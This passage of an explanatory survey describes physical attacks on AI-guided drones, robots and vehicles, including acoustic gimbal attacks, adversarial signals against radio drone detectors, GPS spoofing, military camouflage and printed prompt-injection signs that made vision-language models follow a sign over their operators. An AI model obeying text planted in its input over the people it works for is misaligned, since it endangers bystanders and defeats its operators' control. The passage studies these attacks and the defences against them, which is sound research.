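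PercepGuard's results in other studies also depend on the attack. Its developers reported that it caught 99% of attacks with 5% false alarms. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), other researchers tested it on 147 sequences in which altered cars were misclassified as pedestrians, and it scored 0.781 on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. But it flagged only 4 of 400 scenes in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), where the attack shifted the bounding boxes slightly. Checking whether a vehicle could physically make the apparent motion worked better in that study.

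A similar problem arises when vehicles share and compare sensor data. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) found that checking whether the vehicles' data agreed at a single moment worked poorly against false data designed to look consistent. A defence that also tracked motion and each vehicle's past reliability recovered substantially more of the lost accuracy.

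None of the three checks on the drone measured distance directly. If a drone flies 5 metres forward and the box stays the same size, the person should have walked 5 metres away. A depth sensor could show that the person hasn't moved, and the flight software could refuse to fly closer than a set limit, whatever the box size. An attacker would then have to deceive the sensor too, which the experiments with stripes showed is possible with some stereo cameras.

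Defences inside the tracker are less developed. Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training or certified defence made specifically for this kind of tracker. One method cleans each image by repeated calculation, but they consider it too slow for a drone, which can lose its target if the tracker falls behind.

### Sound that makes a drone follow someone else

An attacker can also disturb the camera itself. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) targets the gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera steady. The gimbal's gyroscope measures rotation with a tiny vibrating mass. Sound at the right frequency shakes the mass, so the gyroscope registers rotation that isn't happening, and the motors turn the camera to compensate.

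Trackers generally assume that a target moves only slightly between frames. If the view shifts suddenly while a second person is nearby, that person may appear where the tracker expects its target, and the drone then follows the wrong person. In simulations with five trackers, the attack switched the target in 75.0% of trials and made the tracker lose the target in another 18.6%. The reported success rate in real-world tests on a commercial drone, some on a bench and some in flight, was 95.5%.

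Besides the umbrella, the attacker needs an identical gimbal to study in advance and equipment that follows the drone and both people in real time. The most reliable version also requires a sound-emitting device on the drone, which someone posing as a maintenance technician could attach. Li and colleagues also tested a version that needs no physical access. They left crowded scenes to future work.

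### Hiding a drone from a radio detector

A person with an umbrella has to know that a drone is there. Airports and power plants try to spot drones with detectors, many of which pick up the radio signals between a drone and its operator. Software turns the signals into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and frequency along the other, and a neural network looks for each drone model's characteristic marks. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) cites accuracies above 95% for such methods. Those figures can be too optimistic if testers train and test the network on different pieces of the same long recording.

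Because the detector examines a picture, it can fall for adversarial examples. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, added a second transmitter that sends a computed signal $\delta$ alongside the drone's own signal $x$. They chose $\delta$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{evade}}(x+\delta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{protect}}(x+\delta).$$

The first term falls as the detector becomes less confident that the attacker's drone is present. The second rises if the detector's results for other drones change, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A guard who still sees the usual drones on the screen has less reason to suspect a fault than one whose screen goes blank. Jamming instead drowns out signals with noise, but random noise as strong as the computed signal had almost no effect on detection here.

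The team trained five detectors and attacked them with a signal computed on separate stand-in models of the same five designs. A DJI Mavic 2 Zoom transmitted from 3, 5 and 7 metres away. Without the attack, the detectors missed 0.2% to 9.6% of its signals. With it, they missed at least 99% in 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, and 71.5% to 90.7% in the other four. During the attack, they missed at most 18.3% of other drones' signals, not much more than the 14.7% maximum without it.

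Seven metres is a very short range for a detector that guards an airport, but the attack could in principle work from farther away if the drone carried the second transmitter, because both signals would then weaken with distance in the same proportion. Other limits are more serious. The drones were tested in an office, switched on but not flying, and the target stayed on a fixed channel. In digital tests, the method worked poorly for some other combinations. With two of the five designs, a detector's score for the Mavic Pro stayed at 0.9 or above, out of 1. The researchers tested no commercial detector. A drone that flies a programmed route without transmitting would escape a radio detector anyway, so operators of important sites also need radar, cameras or microphones.

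### Stalking victims and fleeing suspects

Xie and colleagues call their method an attack but note that the person holding the umbrella may be the one who needs protection. Bell (2026) writes in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* that people being stalked could use it to get rid of a harassing drone, while criminals could use it to escape a police drone. A captured drone may also contain flight logs that help identify its pilot, which is useful because a victim otherwise sees only the drone. Police1's *What happens when a drone stalks you?* (2025) describes a woman in Rockingham County, Virginia, whose fight against a stalking drone led to a conviction.

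The umbrella is an unreliable defence for a stalking victim. She would need to have it with her, and it would need to work on that particular drone. If the stalker is steering by hand, the size of the tracker's box makes no difference. Even a successful attack brings spinning propellers towards her, and she still has to catch the drone or knock it down.

A suspect might find the umbrella even less useful against police drones. Xie and colleagues mention a Skydio police drone that can read number plates from about 250 metres and follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres. Halving the box would bring a drone at 250 metres only to 125 metres, and the pattern might not work on a camera that far away. The risk is greater for small drones that follow people closely, but the team didn't test any police models.

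The researchers reported the weakness to DJI and HoverAir before publishing. Lead author Shaoyuan Xie says that if taking control is this easy, the use of such drones in public or for law enforcement "should be reconsidered". A software update could fix the distance rule without anyone giving up the drones, but it would protect drones used by stalkers as well as those used by police.

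## Written signs that redirect drones and vehicles run by vision-language models

The tracker that the umbrella fools follows shapes and colours and cannot read words. Some experimental drones, cars and robots now also use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds in text. Such a model can read signs, and in several experiments it has followed a sign's instructions instead of its operator's.

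### How a text answer becomes a command

Robots cope badly with situations missing from their training data, such as an unusual road layout. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) explain that developers hope the common-sense reasoning of vision-language models will help robots handle these situations. A drone making an emergency landing could photograph the rooftops below and ask the model which one is free of people. A police drone could look for a car that an officer has described in words, and a patrol robot could plan its own inspection of a building.

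Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, used a simple version of this design on a small ground vehicle:

1. Prompt: the developer writes a fixed text, called the system prompt, which describes the model's task and lists six permitted answers, such as "turn left" and "stop". The user adds an instruction.
2. Image: the vehicle's camera sends pictures to a server.
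3. Answer: the model picks one of the permitted answers.
4. Action: ordinary software translates the answer into a command to the vehicle's controls.

The model's answer is $y=f(p,I)$, where $p$ is the text from the developer and the user, and $I$ is the image. The model converts both into the same kind of internal numbers, and nothing in those numbers reliably separates the developer's or user's words from words on a wall. Attackers already exploit this weakness in chatbots by hiding instructions in web pages and documents, a technique called prompt injection. They can attack a robot by printing an instruction and placing it in view of the camera.

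### The CHAI experiments

Burbano and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Santa Cruz, first posted their study in October 2025. CHAI stands for command hijacking against embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine. The method looks for a wording $w$ and an appearance $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_{w,\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i;w,\theta))=y_i^{*}\big].$$

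Here $g$ places the sign in image $I_i$, and $y_i^{*}$ is the command the attacker wants. The sum counts the images in which the sign works, so the search favours a sign that works from many viewpoints, as with the toy turtle. The search needs no gradient. A second language model proposes short phrases and receives feedback on which ones succeeded, and an optimiser then tries combinations of phrases and colours.

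The team tested the attack on three tasks. In the landing task, a drone chose between an empty roof and a crowded roof with a sign on it. In the driving task, a research system called DriveLM answered a series of questions about photographs of real streets and then chose an action. In the tracking task, a system called CloudTrack searched for a police car, and the attacker put lettering on a civilian car.

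For comparison, the team ran SceneTAP, an earlier method from Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024). Given one image and one question, SceneTAP uses a language model to choose a plausible wrong answer and a natural place to write it. The table shows how often the target model gave the attacker's answer. GPT-4o is a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL is a smaller model with public weights.

| Task and model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI on new images |
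|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving, InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

Burbano and colleagues also report a peak of 95.5% for tracking. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) lists 68.1% for landing, slightly below the figure in the table. InternVL often made the wrong choice without any attack (see the "no sign" column). On new driving images it did so 33.1% of the time, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

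CHAI outperformed SceneTAP partly because the comparison let it test many signs on the target and keep the best, while SceneTAP got only one attempt. SceneTAP was also designed to make its text blend into the scene, and CHAI was not. Tuning a separate CHAI sign for each landing image raised success to 84.4% on those images but lowered it to 48.4% on new ones. An attacker who doesn't know exactly where the drone will be is therefore better off with the general sign.

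Many signs failed, and colour affected whether they worked. In one driving example, the model correctly chose to stop while pedestrians were crossing, despite two signs telling the car to go forward. When the researchers slightly changed the colours of one sign but kept its wording, the model chose to proceed. The model doesn't always give the same answer to the same picture, so chance may have played a part, but the landing tests showed the same effect on a larger scale. In those tests, CHAI's phrases fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% in optimised colours. SceneTAP's wording worked only 6.3% of the time, even after the researchers optimised its colours. They don't know why colour matters so much when the model can read the text either way.

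### A collision course in a university hallway

The team also printed signs for a small robotic car in a university building. A second robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the wrong command, to proceed, in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the second robot, and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. InternVL's error rates in the same three conditions were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%.

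GPT-4o's written explanations mentioned the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Those percentages appear to be based on the model's responses to photographs from the car's camera, with varied lighting and positions, rather than on actual collisions.

The team tested the whole sequence from picture to landing in a flight simulator. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with a sign. Every run used the same flight path, which made the attacker's job easier.

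### How a sign differs from an adversarial patch

A CHAI sign works through the meaning of its words, unlike an optimised patch on a road sign, which exploits patterns that people don't perceive as meaningful. A bystander can therefore read a CHAI sign and may report it. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the team's tests, and some passers-by would find these harder to understand. An attacker could also show the text on a screen and switch it off afterwards.

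The sign's meaning also helps it work on unfamiliar models, because every model that reads English has learned what the words mean. Invisible pixel changes, by contrast, depend on one model's weights. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) computed pixel changes that redirected an open model in up to 94% of digital tests. The same kind of changes worked at most 14% of the time on InternVL and about 1% on GPT-4o.

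Burbano and colleagues also tried an ordinary adversarial patch on the landing task, with full access to the model. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time. One covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time, but a patch that large is hardly practical. These tests targeted a different model, LLaVA, so they don't show exactly how much better a written sign works.

### Whether better readers are easier to deceive

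*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that all the models it tested could recognise text in a picture, but only the larger ones could follow it as an instruction. Burbano and colleagues think their signs worked on new images with GPT-4o because it reads text better. These findings suggest that robots will become more vulnerable as their models get better at reading, unless developers also teach them which text to ignore.

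Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the two abilities separately. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, placed a printed note in the scene, and asked three models to plan a robot arm's next move. If $M$ means that the model mentions the note in its reasoning and $C$ means that it complies, the attack success rate is approximately

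$$P(\text{success})\approx P(M)\,P(C\mid M).$$

| Model | Mentioned the note | Complied after mentioning it | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Gemini mentioned the notes most often but complied less readily than GPT-4o. Qwen did best on both measures, so a model that reads notes well does not necessarily follow them. The wording mattered at least as much as the model. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes presented as coming from an operator, a safety system or another authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes written to change the sorting rule worked only when the operator had spelled one out, so a more detailed command gave the attacker something extra to change.

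The experiment covered 5,670 trials, but most came from running the same picture and command ten times, and no robot arm moved. The 20 notes were written by hand rather than optimised, so a determined attacker might do better. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) attacked much newer models with images adapted to its targets. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed private data in at least 99% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 90%, although their instructions forbade it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also made a software call chosen by the attacker in 47% of attempts. Those attacks used image files rather than signs in front of a robot, but they suggest that newer models are probably still vulnerable.

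### What the attacker has to know

CHAI assumes that the attacker can query the target model and knows its task and system prompt. In the tracking task, the attacker therefore knew which police force's car the drone was looking for. Burbano and colleagues argue that such information often appears in product documentation or leaks. That may be true of commercial products, but it is a stronger assumption for police or military systems.

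Ling and colleagues made signs that worked even when the attacker didn't know the user's instruction, although the attacker still knew the robot's name. On a real ground vehicle, the attack's success rate in navigation tasks ranged from 80% to 98% across six models, all from 2024 or earlier. The team counted a success whenever the attacker's chosen word appeared in the model's answer, so these rates could include answers that mentioned the word without obeying it.

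Distance was a bigger obstacle. In a separate test, the signs succeeded 81% to 99% of the time from 1 metre, but only 5% to 36% from 5 metres. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, they succeeded at most 31% of the time. Letters must be 25 times as tall to look the same size from 25 metres as from 1 metre, so a note that can stop a slow indoor robot would have to be enlarged to the size of a billboard to influence a fast car in time.

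All these vehicles were research platforms. Ling and colleagues say the models' slow responses currently limit their use in safety-critical driving, where they mostly assist other software. A sign that misleads a model in that role may cause it to describe the road wrongly without changing the car's course.

### Models that output movements directly

A vision-language-action model produces the robot's movements without a text command in between. Recent tests of robot arms suggest that many such models pay little attention to language of any kind, so they may not be more exposed to written orders than models that issue text commands. In *LangForce* (2026), the scenes alone revealed most of what the robot was supposed to do, so a model trained without any instructions completed 44.6% of its tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

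*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested robots with instructions to pick up a visible object other than the one they had learned to expect in a scene. All the models mostly went for the expected object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found the same behavior in three models, but models in the π family followed the instruction, at least to the extent of moving to where the requested object had stood during training.

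A robot that barely responds to its operator's words may also ignore an attacker's sign, though none of these experiments tested signs. This would be poor protection, because the robot would ignore a genuine warning too. It also might not last, since developers are trying to make these models follow instructions better. Some driving models of this type write out their reasoning before they choose a path. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked such models by corrupting their text input but not their camera images, so it doesn't show whether a roadside sign could have the same effect.

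### Removing text from the scene

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore all text in the image. Samarakoon and colleagues compared this with asking the same model in a separate call whether the plan matched the operator's command, and with covering all detected text before the model received the image.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
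| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even with the warning, GPT-4o obeyed two of the notes every time when given one particular command. Covering the text stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but the notes were clearly printed and always lay in the same place. Handwriting on a crumpled bag would be a harder test for the text detector.

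Sorting fruit also requires no reading, so removing the text did not hinder the robot. But a delivery robot needs to read door numbers, and a car needs to read road signs. Ling and colleagues tried covering only suspicious keywords, which preserved more useful text but let more attacks through, because the words on a harmful sign can all be harmless on their own.

### Separating what the robot sees from what it obeys

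Chang and colleagues tested whether a system could ignore misleading text while still acting on useful warnings. In one comparison, GPT-5 without a defence followed none of the misleading text, but it acted on only 3.7% of the useful warnings. It seemed to resist attack only because it ignored nearly all the text in the picture. A filter that removed all embedded instructions had the same fault and scored zero for both kinds of text.

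The paper's own defence uses three calls to a model. The first lists any text and symbols in the image, the second classifies them as a legitimate constraint or an attempt to change the task, and the third makes the plan. With this defence, GPT-5 acted on 97% of the useful warnings and still followed none of the misleading text. Six of the seven models acted on at least 90% of the useful warnings, but DeepSeek acted on only 38%.

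When the team used only the call that lists the text, without the judging step, the share of misleading instructions that Gemini 2.5 Pro followed rose from 5.5% to 36%. This is probably because the sign's words then reached the planner as ordinary text, which models tend to follow more readily than words in a picture.

Most of the measured tests involved image editing or simulated household tasks. The team showed two driving examples. The protected model ignored a misleading billboard and stopped at a "Road Closed" sign, while the unprotected model got both wrong. Three calls also take longer than one. If each took a second, a car at 30 miles per hour would travel about 40 metres before the model produced a plan. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies scene text that makes a model reason for longer, which could add to the delay.

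A forged "Road Closed" sign would probably still work, because the judging step can assess whether a sign makes sense in the scene but can't identify who put it there. The Denver man's traffic cones exploited the same weakness. Requiring digital signatures on signs would help in a warehouse with a few known staff, but Burbano and colleagues point out that this would fail on a public street, where a car may have to obey a road worker it has never encountered.

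### Limits on motion that no sign can change

Another safeguard would be a separate controller that the language model can't overrule. If a vehicle moves at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react and brakes at deceleration $a$, the controller could apply the brakes whenever the nearest obstacle is closer than

$$d_{\min}=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, needs 45 centimetres to stop. As with a minimum distance for tracking drones, an attacker would also have to deceive the distance sensor.

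None of the sign experiments measured how much such a limit on motion would help, but it should have kept the hallway car from hitting the robot in front of it, whatever GPT-4o commanded. A similar limit could keep a drone from landing where a separate detector finds people. It would not stop the police drone from following the wrong car, because that flight is no more dangerous than following the correct one.

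## Jamming, decoys and camouflage against AI-guided drones in war

Remote pilots still fly the drones on Ukraine's battlefields, according to *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the University of Texas Radionavigation Lab. The pilot watches live video from the drone and steers it by radio. An enemy can jam the link with radio noise. The link is weakest near the target, where the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers.

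Jamming is pushing developers to move part of the pilot's job onto the drone. Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones forward in Ukraine") that neural networks in Ukraine now recognise objects and steer drones on the last stretch of their flight. Radio noise doesn't affect a model that works from the drone's own camera, so the defender has a reason to try deceiving the model instead.

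An army might accept an AI model that can be fooled because jamming can make a human pilot even less reliable. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits the target 60% of the time, and jamming cuts the link on 80% of flights. The pilot then hits on only 12% of flights. Software that hits 40% of the time without the link would hit more than three times as often. Some drones avoid the problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't reach. A person flies these drones all the way, so tricks that work only on AI models don't affect them.

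### Who chooses the target

News reports often call all of these weapons "AI drones", but what a deception has to fool depends on how much the person decides.

| Degree of autonomy | What a person decides | What the software does | What a deception has to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The target and every movement | Keeps the drone stable | The pilot |
| Lock-on by a person | The target | Follows the target and steers the last stretch | The pilot, or later the tracker |
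| Selection by the drone | The area, the kinds of target and the start | Finds, ranks and attacks a target | The detector |

Real systems can fall between these rows. In January 2026, one operator at Camp Blanding in Florida commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets, according to the software company Auterion (Prus, 2026, *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*). Defense and Munitions reports that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while software handled navigation and final guidance. Human approval offers less protection if the person merely accepts a box that the detector has drawn on a blurry picture.

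Weapons that choose their own targets are older than modern image recognition. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters by itself. It homes in on a radio signal, so camouflage paint on a vehicle does not affect its targeting.

### False satellite signals

A drone also needs to know where it is, and most drones rely on satellite navigation for this. The receiver measures how long signals from several satellites take to arrive. For each satellite $i$, the measured distance is

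$$\rho_i=\lVert p-s_i\rVert+c\,b,$$

where $p$ is the receiver's position, $s_i$ the satellite's, $c$ the speed of light and $b$ the error of the receiver's clock. Position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Navigation satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, 2,000 times as far as a jammer at 10 kilometres. At equal power, their signals would arrive four million times weaker, so a jammer can easily drown them out. In spoofing, the attacker sends imitation signals with altered timing, and the receiver calculates a false position. A timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by 300 metres.

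In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth drone that looked largely intact. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed its links and then used false satellite signals to make it land in Iran. US officials blamed a malfunction. Neither government has published evidence that settles the dispute. The encrypted satellite signals available to the US military are much harder to imitate than civilian ones.

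The following June, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas showed that spoofing works on a civilian drone. At White Sands in New Mexico, they sent false signals to a small helicopter hovering several hundred metres away. Its receiver registered a false climb, so the autopilot descended to correct it. A safety pilot took over before the helicopter hit the ground.

One response is visual navigation, in which software matches the ground below with stored aerial pictures or adds up the drone's movement from one camera frame to the next. False radio signals can't alter either calculation. But fog and fresh snow can hide the features the software needs, and small errors in the measured movement accumulate, as they do when a driverless car relies on inertial sensors.

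### A drone that chose its own target in Sweden

In January 2026, a small drone over a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped explosives on it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) ("Without human intervention: Swedish AI drone chose its own target"). People had defined the mission and pressed the start button. They had also drawn the map the drone relied on, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). Scaleout, the Swedish company that supplied the AI, belongs to a NATO programme for start-ups, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*.

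Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the software works:

1. Detection: a model on a small onboard computer finds and labels vehicles in each camera frame.
2. Position: the software estimates each vehicle's distance from its size in the picture and the known dimensions of its type, then averages the estimates over many frames.
3. Ranking: a formula scores the vehicles and selects the one with the highest score.
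4. Memory: if the drone loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and keeps looking.
5. Steering: once it finds the target again, the drone follows it continuously and closes in.

Each detection took about 30 milliseconds, during which the drone moves 60 centimetres at a speed of 20 metres per second. Scaleout says single distance estimates were off by up to 5%, but that the average came within 1 to 2 metres of the true position. Averaging reduces only random errors. If the model mislabels a vehicle, the software uses the wrong dimensions, and every estimate is off in the same direction.

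As with the cars that store road signs, this memory makes hiding harder, because a single detection may be enough.

The accounts of the test don't fully agree. The headline of Downing (2026), *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, refers to "zero external comms", but InternetUA reports a pilot on standby and a continuous connection throughout the exercise. Both can be true if the software never used the connection, but then the test did not show how the drone performs under jamming. Scaleout describes a mission without GPS assistance but lists GPS drift as a source of position error, so the drone apparently used satellite navigation at least some of the time.

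The accounts differ even on the aircraft's name. Scaleout calls it the Airolit S1, and InternetUA calls it ALMA, a drone made by BAE Systems. InternetUA reports that BAE's press release about the event did not mention the strike. None of these accounts mentions an attempt to deceive the drone, but Scaleout concedes that camouflage and unfamiliar targets make its model less accurate over time.

### Russian trucks with zebra stripes

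In late May 2026, pictures of oddly painted Russian army trucks began to appear on social media. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* describes two patterns, one of broad stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both used white paint over dark green and covered nearly the whole truck, including the wheels. The paint resembles the "dazzle" camouflage that navies used on ships in the First World War.

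Pro-Russian bloggers wrote that the zebra paint on Russian trucks was meant to confuse enemy drones' automatic tracking, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 article. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, also thought the aim was almost certainly to complicate targeting. Photographs confirm that the paint exists, but its purpose is a plausible inference, and nobody has published a measurement of its effect.

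Humphreys, who led the 2012 spoofing test, thinks the paint can work. In the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he explains that it pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the model was trained on. Unlike a computed pattern, the paint only needs to differ from what the model has learned, but it is less reliable because the painter can't predict how a particular model will respond.

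Humphreys also expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Developers would need thousands of pictures of dazzle-painted vehicles to retrain the model, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Scaleout wants to shorten this cycle. Under its plan, each battalion's ground station trains on its own drones' recordings and shares only the changes to the model. One unit's encounter with a new camouflage would then improve every other unit's drones. Sharing could also spread the effects of poisoned training data, because if one unit mistakes decoys for real vehicles and labels them that way, every unit's model picks up the error.

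A thermal camera may still detect a striped truck by the heat of its engine. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the paint's effect also depends on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

Human operators are a more basic problem for the paint. UAS Vision's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint to Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* notes that an operator still takes part in or supervises the critical decisions on many AI-assisted drones. White stripes might even make a green truck easier for that operator to spot.

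### Decoys that fool people, radar or software

Reports of decoys are more common than reports of special paint, but few show that anyone deceived an AI model. On 9 November 2026, Miller reported in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* that Russian forces were placing mannequins in trenches. The Ukrainian agency УНН, in *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026), described false firing positions with mannequins in occupied territory, meant to distract drones with machine vision. Mannequins could distract human pilots just as well, so their presence doesn't show whether they were meant to fool a person or an AI model.

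In December, Ukrainian drone operators described a dummy launcher they had recognised, which stood in plain view near much better hidden real equipment, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*. A decoy that works may be recorded as a destroyed launcher, so such reports probably overrepresent failures, and photographs of decoys can't be used to estimate how often they succeed.

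Decoys in the air have had a clearer effect, though mainly on radar and defence budgets. Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed foam or wooden drones into its air raids, as Maurin (2026) describes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*. A lens inside each one reflects radar strongly enough for air defences to treat it as an armed drone. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars. Ukraine responded with an interceptor drone that costs about $2,500.

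Maurin served in the war and now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has an interest in their success. He describes making a fake radio call in January 2025 from a command post at Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a trench. Two Russian soldiers came out to check, which revealed that Russia held the position. The call deceived people, and Maurin acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal and "not an observed result". Even so, deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed systems in the US Army's new concept of operations, according to *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026).

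### Computed patterns seen from the air

Researchers have taken measurements that the reports from Ukraine can't provide, but under much easier conditions. For *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) computed patterns to hide cars from an overhead detector. They pasted the patterns into aerial pictures, then printed them and filmed three cars from about 40 metres up in a side street and 60 metres up over a car park. Without a pattern, the detector scored 56.2 on a common accuracy scale from 0 to 100.

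| Position of the pattern | Accuracy with a random pattern | Accuracy with a computed pattern | Detector's confidence in the street test, compared with no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 | 20–34% |
| On the ground around the car | 27.3 | 7.5 | 43–75% |

In the digital test, a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's score by 36 points, and the computed pattern lowered it by only 14 more. Most of the drop therefore came from covering part of the car, which almost anything could do. The street test had no random pattern for comparison, so it can't show how much of the drop in confidence was due to the computation. In the test over the car park, the roof pattern reduced confidence to between 21% and 75% of its original level. Woo and Lee knew the internals of the detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018.

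Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, set stricter limits. Their program could use only colours measured on a real printer, and the pattern had to fit on one flat panel of a vehicle. They also simulated the loss of detail with camera height. In their example, each pixel of the aerial picture covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a pattern 2 metres wide is about 36 pixels across, and details smaller than a pixel are lost.

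The team compared each result with a control pattern of the same size. Relative to the control, their patterns raised the failure rate of any of the four object detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points. The patterns worked better against some models that label every pixel of a picture. When the team printed and photographed the patterns, it found no effect. But the test was small and could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, so the 12.1% predicted by the simulation is still possible.

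Clothing gave stronger results in computer tests. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a camouflage pattern that hid people from one detector in 93% of test images. On seven other detectors, the rate ranged from 40% to 96%. A pattern computed on a different detector, YOLOv8, worked only 14% of the time on its successor, YOLOv9. The team also printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed a wearer from a drone. However, the training simulated cameras only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizon, and drones often film from steeper angles.

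Other experiments were less like combat conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used a driving simulator and 1:24 scale toy cars. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that many published patterns are conspicuous or need colours that are hard to produce with real pigments and fabrics. Its method arranges a fixed set of camouflage colours into angular shapes.

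None of these experiments tested a military drone. An army keeps its models secret and can replace them, and mud and netting cover painted surfaces. The low transfer from YOLOv8 to YOLOv9 suggests that even a routine software update could defeat a computed pattern. Crude, unfamiliar paint may therefore be a more realistic threat than a computed pattern, although researchers have tested it less.

### Claims of accuracy and sceptical practitioners

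In 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15%, an army needs nearly seven drones per hit on average, compared with 1.3 at 75%. But such rates depend on which flights one counts, and an army may use the new drones first on easier targets or with its best crews.

Companies mostly offer demonstrations. Auterion reports three hits on three targets. If the attempts were independent and the company left out no failures, that result is compatible with a true hit rate of about 37%. Scaleout reports how precisely its drone located vehicles, but not how often the drone chose the right one.

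Marc Lange, who tests such systems and writes as techwars (2026), says that most demonstrations of interceptor drones produce few or no hits. He blames sensors and software that are hard to train and often produce false readings on their own, and points out that Ukraine employs thousands of interceptor pilots. Lange gives no figures and was advertising his own series of articles on the subject. He is also writing about drones that must hit another small drone at hundreds of kilometres per hour, which is much harder than finding a truck on snow. Companies have little reason to publish videos of misses, so his account and theirs could both be accurate.

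### When a deceived weapon strikes civilians

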